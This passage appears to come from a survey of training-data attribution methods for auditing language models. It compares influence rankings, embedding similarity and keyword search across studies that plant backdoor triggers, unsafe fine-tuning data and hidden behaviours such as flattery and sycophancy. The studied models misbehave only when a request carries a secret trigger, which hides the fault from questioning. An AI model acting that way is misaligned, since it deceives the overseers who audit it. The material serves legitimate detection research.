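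An auditor's success in searching the training data is not evidence that training-point rankings work, because a search starts from a suspicion and a ranking starts from a model output. Suppose the model adds chocolate to a vegetable soup. An auditor who finds this odd can search the training data for "chocolate in unsuitable recipes", and may find an article claiming that reward models favour chocolate. To use a training-point ranking, she would submit the soup recipe as the query. She wouldn't have to put her suspicion into words, but she would need to have obtained the odd recipe first.

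The ranking might also fail because the training example that taught the behaviour may not resemble the query. This problem didn't arise with X-rays, because a tagged training X-ray looks like the tagged query. An article about reward models may not contain a recipe at all, so the nearest neighbours of the soup recipe could easily be other soup recipes. An influence function might still find the article, since it estimates a training example's effect on the model rather than its resemblance to the query, but only if the estimate is accurate.

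### Reading the data before choosing a query

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) measured the value of access to the training data more directly. Companies let customers fine-tune a language model, or train it further on their own examples. Some customers might use this to remove the model's safeguards. Egler and colleagues built eight harmful fine-tuned models and five harmless ones, and confirmed that each attack worked before including it. An AI agent then audited each model 20 times and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10.

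The agent's generic instructions didn't hint at particular attacks. The agent also didn't know whether there was anything to find, whereas in the game designed by Marks and colleagues the model always had a fault. The agent's position was therefore closer to that of an engineer deciding whether to approve a model.

The table shows the share of audits of harmful models that the agent flagged, at two rates of false alarms on harmless ones.

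| Tools available to the agent | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning the model before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Viewing training examples | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Questioning and viewing examples | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus harmful requests adapted to the attack | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus summaries of the whole training set | 4.2% | 59.5% |
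| The same, plus running code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The drop to 4.2% is probably weak evidence about summaries. There were only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false-alarm rate allows just one to reach the threshold. If two harmless audits score 9, the threshold has to rise to 10, and most of the harmful models then fall below it. In the steadier 5% column, viewing training examples alone was about six times as effective as questioning alone.

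Questioning did so badly because many of the harmful models misbehave only when a request has a special form, such as a code or a trigger phrase. Someone who doesn't know the form could question such a model for days and see nothing wrong. The training examples contain the form, so the agent could copy it and test whether the model responded. An explanation by training examples works in the opposite order, starting with a query and then finding the examples. The engineer with the X-rays needed a tagged query before a ranking could show her tagged images, but if she looks through the training images first, she can find the tag there and use it in a query.

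Reading training examples also has limits. In one attack, only 1% of the examples were harmful. The agent viewed examples one at a time in audits of about 20 turns, so even if it had spent every turn on a random example, it would have had only an 18% chance of seeing a harmful one. It found this attack through summaries of the whole set. The agent did worst on a training set of number sequences written by a misaligned model, in which no example looks harmful to a reader. An influence ranking, which the agent didn't have, might help locate damaging examples like these because it doesn't depend on how they look, but an auditor shown the top ten sequences would still see only numbers.

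### Recovering planted examples with a ranking

Other experiments do test training-point rankings on language models, but without an auditor. The experimenter plants examples, chooses a query that brings out the planted behaviour, and counts how many of the planted examples rank near the top.

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. They confirmed that models trained on the mixture behaved unsafely more often than models trained on the harmless conversations alone. They compared gradient-based ranking methods, including influence functions, with ranking by the cosine similarity of last-layer embeddings. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above every harmless one and about 0.01 or less for a random order.

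In a harder version, the harmless part also included safe replies to toxic requests. These resemble the unsafe examples in style, so they act as a control. The table gives the result of the best gradient method in each case. This somewhat overstates how well gradient methods would work in practice, since a user wouldn't know in advance which one to pick.

| Model | Embeddings | Best gradient method | Embeddings, with look-alikes | Best gradient method, with look-alikes |
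|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 0.672 | 0.704 | 0.498 | 0.515 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.759 | 0.695 | 0.597 | 0.510 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.989 | 0.627 | 0.585 | 0.442 |

Embedding similarity did better on both Llama models and slightly worse on Pythia. On the largest model, its score was almost perfect, but adding the look-alikes lowered it by 0.4. Much of the original score must therefore have come from features that unsafe examples share with safe replies to the same kind of request.

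WildGuard, a ready-made classifier of unsafe text that does not use the model under investigation, scored 0.827 without the look-alikes and 0.817 with them. Someone who already suspects unsafe training data may therefore do better searching for it directly than ranking the data by influence. The rankings are still useful for some purposes. When Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples that one gradient method (LESS) ranked highest and retrained the model, it became safer.

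Another test was to find the training examples behind a factual statement. Plain text search does well at this when the statement and its source share words, so Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the sources, for instance Microsoft with Google. They compared gradient methods and embeddings with BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query. On Pythia, the best gradient method put 50% of the relevant examples in its top 50, compared with 37.6% for embeddings and 30.5% for BM25. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the best gradient method and embeddings were almost tied, at 62.6% and 62.5%. The other two gradient methods found only 49.1% and 22.6%, although Jiao and colleagues conclude that gradient methods consistently beat the simpler ones on this test.

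Sindlinger and colleagues also compared how well influence functions and BM25 find sentences that show a given grammatical pattern or fact. For their largest model trained on a general collection of text, the table below shows how many of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the pattern, using the best of three influence methods.

| Pattern | Influence functions, best result | Comparison with BM25 |
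|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 86% | Influence better |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | Up to 51% | About equal |
| Words that need a negation ("not … anymore") | Up to 51% | Influence better |
| "The boy hurt himself" | 30% | BM25 better, with 100% |
| Facts about named people and places | 35% | Influence better |

An auditor could seldom make the comparison behind these scores, because writing the right pair of sentences requires already knowing the pattern. The researchers took each training example's influence on a correct sentence and subtracted its influence on a nearly identical wrong one, such as "The boy hurt herself". This cancels out whatever the two sentences share, which partly explains BM25's perfect score, since only the word "himself" is left to search for. For two of the four grammatical patterns, ranking by the correct sentence alone wasn't enough.

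For facts, the influential sentences were often related to the answer without stating it. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19% mentioned both. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, most of the sentences would mention Paris or France but not both.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) is one of two studies that planted a trigger. The researchers put a short trigger in front of 5% of the instructions in a set of 5,000 training examples and changed the sentiment of the matching replies. Gradient-based rankings did poorly at finding the altered examples, perhaps because these were otherwise so similar to the clean ones. A new method based on the model's internal representations found nearly all of them. However, all the queries already produced the planted behaviour, and an auditor who knew the trigger could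 have found the same examples with a text search.

In *Daunce* (2025), queries that set off the planted behaviour retrieved training examples with the trigger, while unrelated queries retrieved examples on similar subjects. The evidence consists of a few illustrations, but it agrees with the made-up X-ray example, in which an untagged query from another class returned ordinary neighbours.

Training-point rankings may have a clearer advantage when the harmful examples don't resemble the harm. Language models trained on bad advice in a narrow area sometimes behave badly in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Concept Influence* (2026) ranks training examples by their influence on a named trait, such as "evil" or "sycophancy", and checks the ranking by removing examples and retraining. It found that some harmful examples strengthened the trait much more than others.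 *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that the most damaging examples differ from model to model. A keyword search couldn't reveal this, because it returns the same documents whichever model learned from them. However, the researchers in *Concept Influence* had already named the trait when they ranked the examples.

### The missing test with a blinded auditor

None of these experiments gives influence scores to an auditor who doesn't know what the experimenter planted. The audits let people or agents read or search the data, and the ranking tests use queries chosen by someone who knew the answer. A combined test would show whether an auditor can find a revealing query, recognise the planted examples in the ranking and name what they have in common.

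*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 language models that could serve as a starting point, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. To confirm each behaviour, the researchers generated 50 situations meant to bring it out and had another language model score the replies. Every model with a planted behaviour showed it more strongly than the original model did.

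An AI agent with ordinary chat access identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of its audits. With the best extra tool, which generates many varied openings for the model to continue, it succeeded in 58.0%. None of the 13 tool sets let the agent search or rank the training data, but Sheshadri and colleagues have published the data, so other researchers could add a tool that does.

To test whether a ranking helps auditors, researchers would first have to mix the demonstrations of the planted behaviour with many more ordinary conversations. For half of the models, 3,000 of the 6,000 training conversations demonstrated the behaviour. An auditor who read five at random would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one demonstration, so she would hardly need a ranking. If the 3,000 demonstrations were mixed with 3 million ordinary conversations, five random conversations would almost never include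 a demonstration, and a useful ranking would make a visible difference.

Good evidence might still not lead to a correct answer. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced accurate clues that didn't help the agent, because it used them too little, couldn't separate them from the noise, or failed to turn them into a hypothesis. The people who read influential film reviews without highlights may have had similar difficulties. A test that only counts the planted examples in the top ten would not detect these failures.

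### Choosing the few documents a person will read

An auditor can't read thousands of documents, so someone has to decide which ones to show her. The usual choice is the top of the ranking. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, tested whether this is a good choice by trying to rebuild the query's gradient from the gradients of the chosen documents. If $g$ is the query's gradient and $\hat{g}$ is a weighted average of the documents' gradients, fitted to be close to $g$, their score is

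$$10 \log_{10} \frac{\text{average of } \lVert g \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert g - \hat{g} \rVert^2}.$$

A score of 0 means that the documents approximate $g$ no better than a list of zeros does. The squared error is a hundredth of the squared length of $g$ at a score of +20, and a hundred times the squared length at −20.

| Ten documents chosen by | Score |
|---|---|
| Highest influence (DataInf, an approximate influence function) | −22.87 |
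| Highest influence (LESS) | −22.28 |
| Random choice | −2.57 |
| Lowest influence (either method) | −0.14 |
| Most words shared with the query (BM25) | 22.24 |
| BM25, adjusted to cover more varied documents | 30.00 |

The most influential documents scored much worse than random ones, but part of this may come from the score itself. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the average can't shrink long gradients to fit a short one. Suppose the query's gradient has length 1 and the only chosen document has a gradient of length 14 at right angles to it. The squared error is 1 + 196 = 197, which gives a score of about −23. A document whose gradient is almost zero would score about 0, even though the reader would learn nothing from it. This would explain why the least influential documents scored better than random ones. Schoenegger and Roth instead argue that the least influential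 documents are the least likely to push the model away from its original answer.

BM25's success is more informative, because documents with tiny gradients can't produce a score of 22. Schoenegger and Roth also trained models for one step on the chosen documents. Higher scores went with larger rises in the probability of the original answer among choices that scored above 0 (a rank correlation of 0.58), but the correlation across all choices was only 0.09.

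The study had no planted behaviours and no readers, so it bears on discovery only indirectly. Its advice might even make a planted behaviour harder to find. Schoenegger and Roth prefer varied documents because readers learn little from near-duplicates. In one of their examples, the plain top five included several very similar prompts, and the adjusted selection kept one or two. But repetition may be what alerts an auditor who suspects nothing. She would wonder why she was seeing five articles about reward models that favour chocolate, but could easily dismiss one such article among four unrelated documents as an accident.
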